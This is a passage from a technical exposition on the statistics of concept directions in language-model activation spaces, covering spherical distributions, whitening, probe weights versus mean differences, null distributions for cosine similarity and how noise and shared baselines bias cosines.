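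A method that assumes rotational symmetry averages the two squared standard errors, (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, and draws a circular cone with a half-angle of √(5.99 × 2.125) = 3.6°. This cone is too narrow from east to west and three times too wide from north to south. It still contains the true direction in about 92% of samples, so checking coverage alone would hardly reveal the problem. But it wrongly includes a direction 2.5° to the north, which is five standard errors from the estimate, and wrongly excludes one 4.5° to the east, which is only 2.25 standard errors away.

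Beran's bootstrap cone restores 95% coverage by widening to about 4.0°, but it is still round. In three dimensions, it is better to estimate the two variances and the covariance and draw the ellipse, but in 4,096 dimensions the covariance matrix is again too large to estimate.

### Uneven noise in thousands of dimensions

The error formula, the unbiased estimate of ρ² and split-half reliability use only squared lengths and independence, so they hold on average even when the noise is uneven. Uneven noise does change how much the results vary from sample to sample.

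Let λⱼ be the share of the noise variance that lies along the j-th of d − 1 perpendicular directions. Under rotational symmetry every share is 1/(d − 1), and the standardised Watson statistic W̃ has a standard deviation of 1 when the named direction is the true one. In general its standard deviation is

√((d − 1) Σλⱼ²).

Suppose ten directions carry half of the noise in equal parts, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 4,085. Then Σλⱼ² is 0.025, and the standard deviation is 10. The nominal 5% test would reject the true direction in about 38% of samples. The reciprocal of Σλⱼ² is the effective dimension of the noise, which is about 40 here.

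The ring of plausible directions widens by the same factor. For ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, it runs from roughly 32° to 58° with the uneven noise, compared with 43.6° to 46.1° under rotational symmetry. The directions in the ring are also no longer equally plausible, because the error probably lies mostly along the ten noisy directions.

A simple change to the test avoids estimating the covariance. If m is the true direction, the perpendicular parts pᵢ have mean zero. The researcher computes the length of Σpᵢ, multiplies each pᵢ by +1 or −1 at random, recomputes the length, and repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of lengths at least as large as the original. This sign-flip test requires only that pᵢ and −pᵢ be equally likely, so it works however uneven the noise is.

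### Distributions without rotational symmetry

A researcher who wants a full model of the scatter can choose a more flexible distribution. John Kent proposed one in 1982 for the ordinary sphere. Its density is proportional to

exp(κ γ₁ᵀx + β[(γ₂ᵀx)² − (γ₃ᵀx)²]),

where γ₁ is the mean direction, γ₂ and γ₃ are the long and short axes of the oval, and β sets how elongated it is. At β = 0 the distribution is von Mises–Fisher. For tight data the variances along the two axes are about 1/(κ − 2β) and 1/(κ + 2β), so the cloud on the equator corresponds to κ ≈ 194 and β ≈ 85. The Kent distribution extends to higher dimensions, but its normalising constant becomes very hard to compute.

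A sample from the projected normal distribution is a vector drawn from a multivariate normal distribution and divided by its length, so the distribution is easy to simulate. It can be lopsided or have more than one peak. It suits unit differences well because researchers compute them by dividing each activation difference by its length. If the activation differences are normally distributed, the unit differences follow a projected normal distribution exactly.

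A mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions has several clusters, each rotationally symmetric around its own centre. It would suit prompts built from a few templates, where each template has its own direction.

| Distribution | What it adds | Free parameters | With d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Mises–Fisher | | d | 4,096 |
| Kent | oval contours around one mean | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | 8,390,655 |
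| Projected normal, full covariance | any normal covariance before normalising | d(d + 3)/2 − 1 | 8,394,751 |
| Projected normal, k = 16 uneven directions | uneven spread in k directions, even spread elsewhere | d(k + 1) − k(k − 1)/2 | 69,512 |
| Mixture of C = 64 clusters, shared κ | separate clusters | Cd | 262,144 |

The Kent distribution has about 20 times as many parameters as a sample of 100 unit differences has free numbers (409,500). Only its restricted versions are realistic to fit, and even those need strong simplifying assumptions.

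Uneven spread also affects what the averages estimate. Under rotational symmetry, the mean direction and the difference-in-means estimate the same direction. Without that symmetry, some differences are long mainly because of noise along a high-variance direction, and normalising gives them less weight. This shrinks the average's component along that direction, so the two methods can give different answers even with unlimited data.

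### Testing the fit

Most goodness-of-fit tests on spheres ask only whether the data are uniform. Ebner, Henze and Meintanis (2023), in *A unified approach to goodness-of-fit testing for spherical and hyperspherical data*, propose a test for any model that a computer can simulate. It compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random vector X is the average of exp(i tᵀX) for each vector t, with i the square root of −1, and it determines the distribution completely. Few spherical models have a known formula for it, so Ebner and colleagues estimate it from m simulated points y and compare it with the estimate from the n data points x. The weighted squared gap between the two reduces to

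T = (mn/(m + n)) × [average C(x − x′) + average C(y − y′) − 2 × average C(x − y)],

where C is a similarity score that is highest for identical points. T is large when data points resemble one another, and simulated points resemble one another, more than the two groups resemble each other.

When the researcher estimates the model's parameters from the same data, the critical value comes from a bootstrap. The researcher simulates many datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and recomputes T. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the original T exceeds the 95th percentile of the recomputed values. Ebner and colleagues prove that resampling works for a fully specified model. They suggest the refitting version for estimated parameters, a case for which they found hardly any existing tests.

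If C treats all directions alike, T depends only on the cosines between points, so a histogram of those cosines can be a quicker check for activation spaces. With d = 4,096 and R̄ = 0.3, a von Mises–Fisher model predicts that the cosines between pairs of unit differences have a standard deviation of about 0.015. If ten directions carried half of the noise, the standard deviation would be about 0.14. A histogram of the 4,950 cosines from 100 unit differences would show this discrepancy without a formal test.

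### Which distribution predicts transformer activations best?

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) fitted five distributions to activation directions from each of six language models. The directions came from final-layer activations at the last token of 1,024 passages, each 256 tokens long. The five distributions were the uniform distribution, a uniform distribution on a cap around the mean direction, a single von Mises–Fisher distribution, a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, and a projected normal with uneven spread in a limited number of directions.

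They divided the source documents about 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, chose the number of clusters or uneven directions on the validation set, and refitted on the training and validation sets combined. They then predicted a quantity that was not used in the fitting. For a test passage at an intermediate layer, this quantity is the share of other passages' final activations that are closer in angle to the passage's intermediate activation than its own final activation is. To predict this share, they replaced the other passages' final activations with 256 points drawn from a fitted distribution, and averaged the result over eight such sets of points.

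The table gives the average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 0.3 means off by about a factor of two. The last column uses real final activations from the training documents instead of simulated ones.

| Model | Uniform | von Mises–Fisher | Mixture | Projected normal | Real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.537 | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.278 | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
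| Gemma-7B | 1.910 | 0.348 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.160 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.657 | 0.642 | 0.186 | 0.139 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

The projected normal has the lowest error among the fitted distributions in five of the six models. Its average error across the models is 0.09 (a discrepancy of about 22%), compared with 0.12 (about 31%) for the mixture and 0.33 (about a factor of 2.1) for the single von Mises–Fisher distribution. In Llama-3-8B, the single von Mises–Fisher distribution does worse than assuming no preferred direction.

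The projected normal's advantage over the mixture is less secure. When Mudarisov and colleagues resampled the test documents, the projected normal was distinguishably better only in Gemma-2B and the two Qwen models. On a separate measure of how closely simulated activations resembled real ones, the mixture did best in Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both mixtures used 64 clusters, the most the researchers tried, so a larger mixture might have done better.

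The study is strong evidence against rotational symmetry for activations, but it doesn't cover activation differences. Subtracting one member of a matched pair from the other removes much of what the two prompts share, including some of the variation in topic and likely next words that could produce clusters in activations. The study also used final-layer activations from miscellaneous web text, whereas a concept direction usually comes from a middle layer and a narrow set of prompts. The same design would work for unit differences if it were used to predict the cosines between held-out pairs.

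### Whitening and the causal inner product

An inner product on activation space has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The corresponding cosine is

uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv).

The ordinary, or Euclidean, inner product takes M to be the identity matrix. Whitening multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a covariance matrix, so that the data used to compute Σ have equal variance in all directions. As *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains, taking ordinary cosines after whitening is the same as taking cosines between the original vectors with M = Σ⁻¹.

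The choice of inner product can greatly change the angle between two directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart. If the variances along the two coordinates are 1 and 0.01, whitening multiplies the second coordinate by ten, so the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are 84° apart. With the variances swapped, they would be 6° apart. For any two directions that are neither identical nor opposite, we can choose an inner product that makes the angle between them any value between 0° and 180°.

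*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training doesn't single out one inner product. A language model computes the probability of each next token from λᵀγ, where λ is the final vector for the context and γ is the token's output vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves these products unchanged. The model's predictions therefore stay the same, but the cosines between differences of output vectors generally change.

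Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that when a token is picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its values on any two separable concepts are independent. If there are also enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, the covariance of the output vectors, Cov(γ), narrows the choice to a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have no principle for fixing these parameters, so they take the simplest member, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) obtains the same inner product by whitening the output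 vectors.

The causal inner product was tested on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, plurals and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and related concepts had larger inner products. The Euclidean inner product also did fairly well, but it gave the direction from frequent to infrequent words large inner products with many unrelated concepts. It also gave a low value for English-to-French with French-to-Spanish, while the causal inner product gave a high one. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the Euclidean one did not.

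The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a related one on categories and hierarchies, reports that the orthogonality found in both appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The larger values among related concepts are stronger evidence, because an inner product that made everything orthogonal would not produce them.

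Park and colleagues define their inner product for differences between output vectors and leave the activations of intermediate layers to future work. Researchers who whiten those activations usually do so with the activations' own covariance, which is a different matrix with a different justification. SAND's whitened version uses a covariance of token embeddings, but only to choose its divisors. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found in all 17 models it examined that concept directions tend to lie away from the directions in which activations vary most. Whitening by the activation covariance enlarges the low-variance directions, so it systematically magnifies the parts of the space where concepts tend to lie.

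Whitening can also change whether a result is statistically significant. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies whitening to the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses cosines to measure whether one group of words is closer than another to a set of attributes. The paper covers seven embedding models and ten sets of words, and sorts the results into those that stay significant after whitening, those that lose significance and those that gain it.

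### Why probe weights differ from mean differences

The same inverse covariance explains why a probe weight vector can point far from the mean difference for the same concept. Suppose the activations in the two classes are normally distributed with means m₁ and m₀ and a common covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at an activation h is

−½(h − m₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m₁) + ½(h − m₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m₀).

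The quadratic terms in h cancel, leaving (m₁ − m₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. This is exactly the form that logistic regression fits, so with ample data its weight vector approaches

w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ = m₁ − m₀.

If the mean difference is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the best classifier's weights are (1, 100). The cosine between the weights and the mean difference is 101/(√2 × √10,001) = 0.71, so the two vectors are 44° apart even though they describe the same concept and have no sampling error. The classifier depends almost entirely on the second coordinate because the classes differ by ten standard deviations along it and by only one along the first.

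The cosine can be much lower, though it is always positive. If the largest variance is r times the smallest, the cosine can fall to 2√r/(1 + r), which is 0.20 for r = 100. In the example, a mean difference of (10, 1) gives this minimum. So a low cosine between a probe and a mean difference is not evidence that they capture different concepts.

The penalty on large weights also changes the probe's direction. For a least-squares probe, it adds a constant c to every variance before the inversion, so the weights become (Σ + cI)⁻¹δ up to scale, where I is the identity matrix. A heavy penalty makes the probe point nearly along the mean difference. In the example, c = 1 raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.95.

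A probe can even put weight on a coordinate that the concept doesn't affect. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) analyses an example with the true concept direction along the first of two coordinates and noise that affects both. If the shared noise lies along the diagonal with variance 1, and each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.1, the probe's weights point along (1, −0.83), about 40° from the concept direction. The second coordinate gets a negative weight because subtracting it cancels much of the noise in the first.

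Pahde and colleagues call classifier weights "filters" and the alternative "patterns". A pattern predicts the activations from the label, rather than the label from the activations, and for two classes it equals the difference in means. To compare the two, they built image datasets in which they controlled the concept by adding timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightening hand X-rays, and swapping the parts of synthetic birds. For each picture, they took the activation with the concept minus the activation without it as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets, patterns had a higher average cosine with the true directions than the weights of a support vector machine. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

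The first result follows partly from the measure itself. The direction with the highest average cosine to a set of vectors is their mean direction, so defining the truth as a set of activation differences favours methods that average. Using the directions to repair a model is a more independent test. In the preprint, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction of a distracting feature. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with four kinds of classifier weights. In ResNet-18, that share barely moved with any method, but accuracy on test pictures that all carried the timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern, compared with at most 0.60 with classifier weights. However, accuracy on clean pictures fell from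 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern, while it stayed at 0.82 or above with classifier weights. The researchers also recommend classifier weights when the goal is to detect a concept rather than to change it.

Park and colleagues draw a similar distinction between measuring and steering. In their theory, a concept's direction among the output vectors, γ̄, serves as a probe on the final context vector, and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ is the vector to add for steering. When they added the male-to-female steering vector at increasing strengths after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely continuation and "king" dropped out of the top five.

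### Which comparisons are legitimate?

The cosine between two concept vectors is informative only if both vectors are of the same kind and the researcher uses the same inner product for both. Even then, the cosine measures something different for each kind of vector. Suppose a second concept has a mean difference of (1, 0) and the variances are still 1 and 0.01.

| Vectors compared | Equivalent M for the mean differences | Cosine | Angle |
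|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences | identity | 0.71 | 45° |
| Whitened mean differences | Σ⁻¹ | 0.10 | 84° |
| Probe weight vectors | Σ⁻² | 0.01 | 89° |

All three calculations are correct. Comparing probe weights applies the inverse covariance twice, once for each probe, so it emphasises low-variance directions even more than whitening does. If the two probes come from prompts with different covariances, no single inner product describes the comparison.

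Before comparing a probe with a mean difference, a researcher should multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, Σ(1, 100) gives back (1, 1). This conversion requires no matrix inversion, because Σw is the covariance between each coordinate of the activations and the probe's score. It works best on prompts that the probe was not trained on. If a probe fits its training labels perfectly, its scores may nearly reproduce those labels, and the conversion then returns little more than the mean difference of the training data.

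Some statements don't depend on the inner product. The product wᵀs of a probe's weights and a steering vector is the amount by which steering changes the probe's score, and it stays the same if the coordinates of the whole space change, provided w and s change accordingly. Parallel mean differences also remain parallel under any invertible linear map. Whether two concepts share a difference-in-means direction therefore doesn't depend on the inner product, but an angle of 30° between their directions does. Yao and colleagues reach a related conclusion about the linear representation hypothesis, which they describe as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Euclidean cosines are meaningful if only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve a representation, but not if every invertible linear map does.

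A paper that reports a cosine should give enough detail for someone else to compute it: the kind of vector, the layer and token position, the matrix M, the data used to estimate any covariance, whether the researcher subtracted the mean first, and any constant added before inverting the covariance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) is a good example. It gives the formula for its whitened cosine, estimates each layer's covariance from the last-token activations of 600 prompts, and adds 10⁻³ to every variance.

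A whitened cosine can also depend heavily on the added constant. A covariance estimated from 600 prompts has a rank of at most 599, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, the estimated variance is zero along most of them. There, the added constant alone sets the weight, at 1/10⁻³ = 1,000. If the variance elsewhere were about 1, a direction with only 1% of its squared length in these dimensions would have about 90% of it there after whitening. Recomputing the cosine with values ten times larger and ten times smaller would show how much the result depends on the constant.

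The paper's whitened cosine between two directions falls from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at layer 30. Since each layer has its own covariance, the change could come from the directions, the inner product, or both. Also reporting the Euclidean cosine at each layer would help separate these causes.

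## What does the cosine similarity of two directions show?

Suppose two concept directions are vectors of the same kind, and their cosine under the ordinary inner product is 0.10. Whether that is large depends on three things besides the concepts. If the space varies much more along some directions than others, sizeable cosines are common by chance. Noise in the estimates pulls the cosine towards zero, and data shared between them usually raises it.

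### Cosines between random directions

The usual baseline is the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. By symmetry, we can take the first direction to be the first coordinate axis, so the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction, a unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. The mean cosine is zero, so the standard deviation is 1/√d.

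The exact distribution takes one more step. The points whose cosine with the first direction equals z form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − z²), and the area of a thin band around that sphere gives the density

f(z) = [Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2))] × (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In three dimensions the exponent is zero and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions the curve is very nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156. A cosine of 0.10 is then 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and a random pair would get that far out about once in seven billion tries.

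Searching through many pairs doesn't raise the largest cosine expected by chance by much. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies the extreme angles among large numbers of random unit vectors. For 1,036 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which form 536,130 pairs, the largest cosine would be only about 0.07.

Researchers use this baseline to set cut-offs. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine between two steering vectors as above baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in its three models. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard deviations instead, which would be 0.11 for embeddings with 768 coordinates. One of its directions is the average embedding of relevant passages minus that of irrelevant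 ones, and the other is the average for machine-written passages minus that for human-written ones.

Both cut-offs assume that the vectors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the 1/√d scaling for independent vectors with mean zero, and warns that real embeddings often have a non-zero mean or uneven spread, which can inflate their similarity. The non-zero mean has the larger effect. In one model in the cross-modal study, pairs of random text activations from the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75, and pairs of one random text activation and one random image activation averaged 0.65. Concept directions mostly avoid the effect of the mean because they are computed from differences, but subtraction doesn't remove uneven spread.

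### Effective dimension

Let u and v be independent random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance matrix Σ. Their squared inner product averages tr(Σ²), where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and their squared lengths average tr Σ. Unless a handful of directions dominate, this gives

variance of the cosine ≈ tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)².

The reciprocal, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), is the effective dimension. It equals d when the variance is the same in every direction and is smaller otherwise. In the earlier example, where ten directions carry half of the variance, it is about 40, so chance cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√40, or 0.16. The cosine of 0.10 that looked like a one-in-seven-billion event is therefore unremarkable, since about half of chance cosines are farther from zero.

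When the two vectors have different covariances, the variance becomes tr(Σ_A Σ_B)/(tr Σ_A × tr Σ_B). The variance is large if both vectors vary mostly along the same directions and small if they vary along different ones.

One can estimate the spread without a covariance matrix by measuring cosines between vectors that ought to be unrelated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) does this with the vectors that successive layers of a Llama model add to an activation, which cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The study counts a layer as partly cancelling the previous one when the cosine between their contributions is below −0.1. For contributions from different tokens, where no cancellation is possible, the cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the uniform value. The cut-off is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean,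 whereas the uniform value would put it more than six away. Under a normal curve, a chance cosine would fall below the cut-off about once in 600 tries. The cut-off is still usable, but a study that checks millions of tokens would find thousands of false cases.

The effective dimension of a set of concept directions can be far smaller. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means directions for 1,036 contrasts related to AI safety, such as warmth against coldness, using matched stories that show one side or the other. In Qwen3-8B, the set has an effective dimension of 10.3. For unit vectors, the reciprocal of this number is the average squared cosine over all pairs, so a typical cosine between two of these concepts has a magnitude of about 0.31. The warmth direction had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, which is ten standard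 deviations above zero under the uniform baseline.

These similarities reflect more than sampling error. Many of the contrasts have a good side and a bad side, and the largest component that the directions share separates the two. But a test against random directions is almost uninformative when nearly any two concepts would pass it. It is more useful to test whether a pair is more similar than two arbitrary concepts from the same set.

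### Matched null distributions

A null distribution describes the values a statistic would take if the relationship being tested did not exist. A matched null keeps some features of the real data and randomises the rest. The researcher draws many random directions from the matched null, computes their cosines, and checks where the observed cosine falls among them.

*Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) sets out several such nulls for word vectors, and *SteerCheck* (2026) does the same for steering vectors.

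| Null distribution | What it keeps | How it can mislead about a cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | only the dimension | too narrow if the variance is uneven |
| Covariance-matched | the covariance of the data | too wide if samples are few |
| Permuted coordinates | each coordinate's own distribution | ignores correlations between coordinates |
| Top eight principal components | the eight directions with most variance | very wide, with a standard deviation of 0.35 |
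| Random signs | the actual activation differences | can contain some of the concept itself |

The covariance-matched null is the default. The researcher estimates the covariance Σ from vectors of the same kind as those being compared (activation differences, if the directions are averages of differences) and draws random vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance. Quigley recommends checking that the simulated vectors have the same effective dimension, which he calls the participation ratio, as the data. For one set of word vectors projected onto the sphere, the simulated value differed from the real one by 13 standard deviations.

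With few samples, the estimated covariance looks more uneven than the true one, and Quigley notes that the null is too concentrated when the number of samples n is at or below d. For cosines the size of the error is easy to work out. If the data are normal with mean zero, the average of tr(Σ²) computed from the sample covariance exceeds the true value by about (tr Σ)²/n, and so

1/(estimated effective dimension) ≈ 1/(true effective dimension) + 1/n.

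With 200 samples from a perfectly even space of 4,096 dimensions, the estimated effective dimension would be about 190. Two directions drawn from the fitted covariance would then have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.072 instead of 0.016. The error is much smaller when the space is uneven. A true effective dimension of 40 would be estimated as 33, giving a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.16. Subtracting 1/n from the reciprocal of the estimate, where n is the number of samples, corrects both cases.

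Shrinkage, a common correction for small samples, mixes the estimated covariance with one that has equal variance in every direction. Quigley points out that this creates the opposite bias, because it spreads the simulated data more evenly than the real data. In the example with effective dimension 40, a half-and-half mixture would cut the standard deviation of chance cosines from 0.16 to 0.08, making ordinary ones look significant.

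Covariance matching can also fail in language models where a few coordinates have enormous values, known as massive activations. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that these coordinates dominate the covariance in the Llama and Qwen families, so nearly all random draws align with them and the null value is close to its maximum. If a single direction carries 90% of the variance, the effective dimension is 1.2 and a typical chance cosine has an absolute value of about 0.9, so a real alignment would not stand out from chance. The proposed remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and recompute both the directions and the null. This changes the inner product, so the new cosine is a different quantity from the original.

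The random-sign null averages the activation differences after flipping their signs at random. Like the sign-flip test, it avoids estimating a covariance. *SteerCheck* warns that these averages can stay aligned with the observed direction, and a short calculation shows by how much. For unit differences, the typical size of the cosine between a random-sign average and the mean direction is the root mean square of the individual differences' cosines with that direction. This is at least R̄, the ordinary mean of those cosines. When R̄ is 0.3, the typical size is therefore at least 0.3, even though the random-sign averages are meant to be unrelated to the mean direction. Subtracting the average difference before flipping the signs removes most of the overlap.

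If a researcher reports the best result of a search, the null distribution should come from repeating that search. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied similarity scores between whole networks, which researchers often report for the best-matching pair of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, so their best score is higher even when the networks are unrelated. They shuffled the correspondence between inputs and recomputed the best score each time. Against this null, much of the reported convergence between large vision and language models disappeared, although the models still tended to agree on which inputs were close neighbours. Choosing the best layer also raises the cosine expected by chance between two concept directions. If chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.16, the largest of 32 independent ones averages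 about 0.33. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the average for a 32-layer model would be lower. Running the full search on each null draw would estimate it directly.

### How noise shrinks a cosine

Chance cosines matter when two concepts may be unrelated. When they are related, noise hides part of the relationship. Let μ_A and μ_B be the true directions, and write the estimates as

a = √r_A μ_A + √(1 − r_A) e_A and b = √r_B μ_B + √(1 − r_B) e_B.

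Here r_A and r_B are the reliabilities of the estimates, and e_A and e_B are unit vectors that represent the errors. Multiplying out aᵀb gives four terms. Three of them contain an error, and if the errors are independent of each other and equally likely to point either way, those three average zero. What remains is

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B).

Varshney (2026, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*) identifies this as the vector form of Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for correlations. Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's version to check that near-zero correlations between language models were not just due to noisy measurements.

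Noise can make two estimates of the same direction look only weakly related. Suppose a concept has ρ = 0.1 and we estimate its direction twice, from separate sets of 100 pairs. Each estimate has a reliability of 0.50, so the expected cosine between them is 0.50, even though the true direction is the same. In 4,096 dimensions with even noise, the observed cosine would rarely differ from 0.50 by more than 0.03, but with an effective dimension of 40, it could easily be 0.4 or 0.6.

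| Reliability of each estimate | Same direction (true cosine 1) | True cosine 0.7 | True cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

When Scherbakov and colleagues built two directions for the same concept from separate sets of eight stories per side, the median cosine was only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. For a typical concept, these directions still ranked two unseen stories, one from each side, correctly 81 to 93% of the time. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, as the error formula predicts from the eight-story figures. For halves of 500 stories, the formula predicts about 0.98, but the reported value is 0.994 to 0.995. The value could be higher because both halves contained the same mix of languages, genres and story set-ups, so that differences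 in the mix added no noise.

Some contrasts have very little noise to begin with. Varshney split harmful and harmless prompts into halves, computed a difference-in-means direction from each half, and compared the two. If the noise is even, their expected cosine is

1/(1 + 4d/(ns²)),

where n is the number of prompts per class before splitting and s is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of one coordinate. (Varshney writes s as ρ, but it is not the mean resultant length.) In simulations with d = 4,096 and n = 512, the cosine averaged 0.22 for s = 3 and 0.76 for s = 10. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, s was between 33 and 61, and the halves agreed at 0.979 to 0.994. Harmful requests and everyday instructions differ in many ways at once, which probably makes them easier to separate than most matched pairs.

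Varshney examines a published cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal directions before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The study that reported it did not give the number of prompts. Applying the measured separations to a model of that size, Varshney estimates that two independent estimates of an unchanged direction would have a cosine of 0.96 to 0.98 with 100 prompts per class, and 0.996 to 0.998 with 1,024. The published cosine could therefore be higher or lower than sampling noise alone would produce, depending on the number of prompts.

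The comparison isn't quite fair, as Varshney acknowledges. A study of quantization normally runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, so the two estimates share most of their sampling error and should agree better than estimates from two independent halves of the data. In Varshney's experiment, with 89 prompts per class, the directions before and after 8-bit quantization had a cosine of 0.9999, well above the 0.983 for independent halves. Shared error could produce such a high value even if the direction were poorly estimated. The 4-bit result is more informative because its cosine of 0.965 was three standard deviations below the 0.980 for independent halves within the quantized model. Shared error can't explain the low cosine, so the direction had probably moved.

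### How shared data raise a cosine

Estimating two directions from some of the same prompts breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. A common case is a shared baseline, where a researcher subtracts the average activation for one set of neutral prompts from both the average for concept A and the average for concept B.

Suppose there is no signal at all, because the three kinds of prompt have the same true mean. Each group has n prompts and equal, even noise, so each sample average has an independent error with expected squared length s²/n, where s now stands for the typical length of one prompt's noise. Call the errors ε_A, ε_B and ε_0. The two directions are proportional to ε_A − ε_0 and ε_B − ε_0. In their inner product, every term averages zero except the squared length of ε_0, which averages s²/n. Each difference has an expected squared length of 2s²/n. In high dimensions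 the cosine is therefore close to

(s²/n)/(2s²/n) = 1/2.

Two directions that contain only noise thus have a cosine of about 0.5, the same as two independent estimates of one real concept with ρ = 0.1 and n = 100. Under the uniform baseline in 4,096 dimensions, this cosine would be 32 standard deviations from zero.

If the baseline has m prompts instead of n, the cosine becomes n/(n + m). It falls to 0.09 when the baseline is ten times as large as each concept group, and rises to 0.8 when the baseline is a quarter as large. Splitting the neutral prompts into two halves, one for each concept, makes the expected cosine zero but the directions noisier.

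When the concepts are real, signal and shared error both contribute. For two estimates with equal reliability r,

observed cosine ≈ r × true cosine + (1 − r) × error cosine,

where the error cosine is 1/2 for a shared baseline of equal size. With r = 0.5, two perpendicular concepts would have an observed cosine of 0.25 and two identical ones 0.75. With r = 0.9, the perpendicular pair would come out at only 0.05, so good data largely remove the problem.

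Sharing a baseline has a second effect, which splitting the baseline doesn't remove because it doesn't come from sampling. If the true means of the two concept groups and the neutral group are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the neutral mean to the other two meet at 60°, so the cosine is 0.5 even with unlimited prompts. Whatever sets the neutral prompts apart, such as their length or format, is part of both differences. Comparing each concept with its own matched contrast helps with this problem.

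### The probes of a reasoning model

Probes trained on the same examples can share errors too. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves Sudoku by repeatedly refining an internal state of 512 coordinates for each cell. They trained linear probes to detect whether the digit in a cell also appears elsewhere in its row, column or 3 × 3 box. Each probe used 32,400 cells for training and 8,100 for validation, and they repeated everything with five random seeds.

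At the final step, probes for the same target but from different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.71, while probes for different targets averaged about 0.95. The row probe was thus more similar to the column probe than to a row probe from another seed. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the three probes probably decode a shared direction for violated constraints. For comparison, they report an average absolute cosine of 0.035 between random directions.

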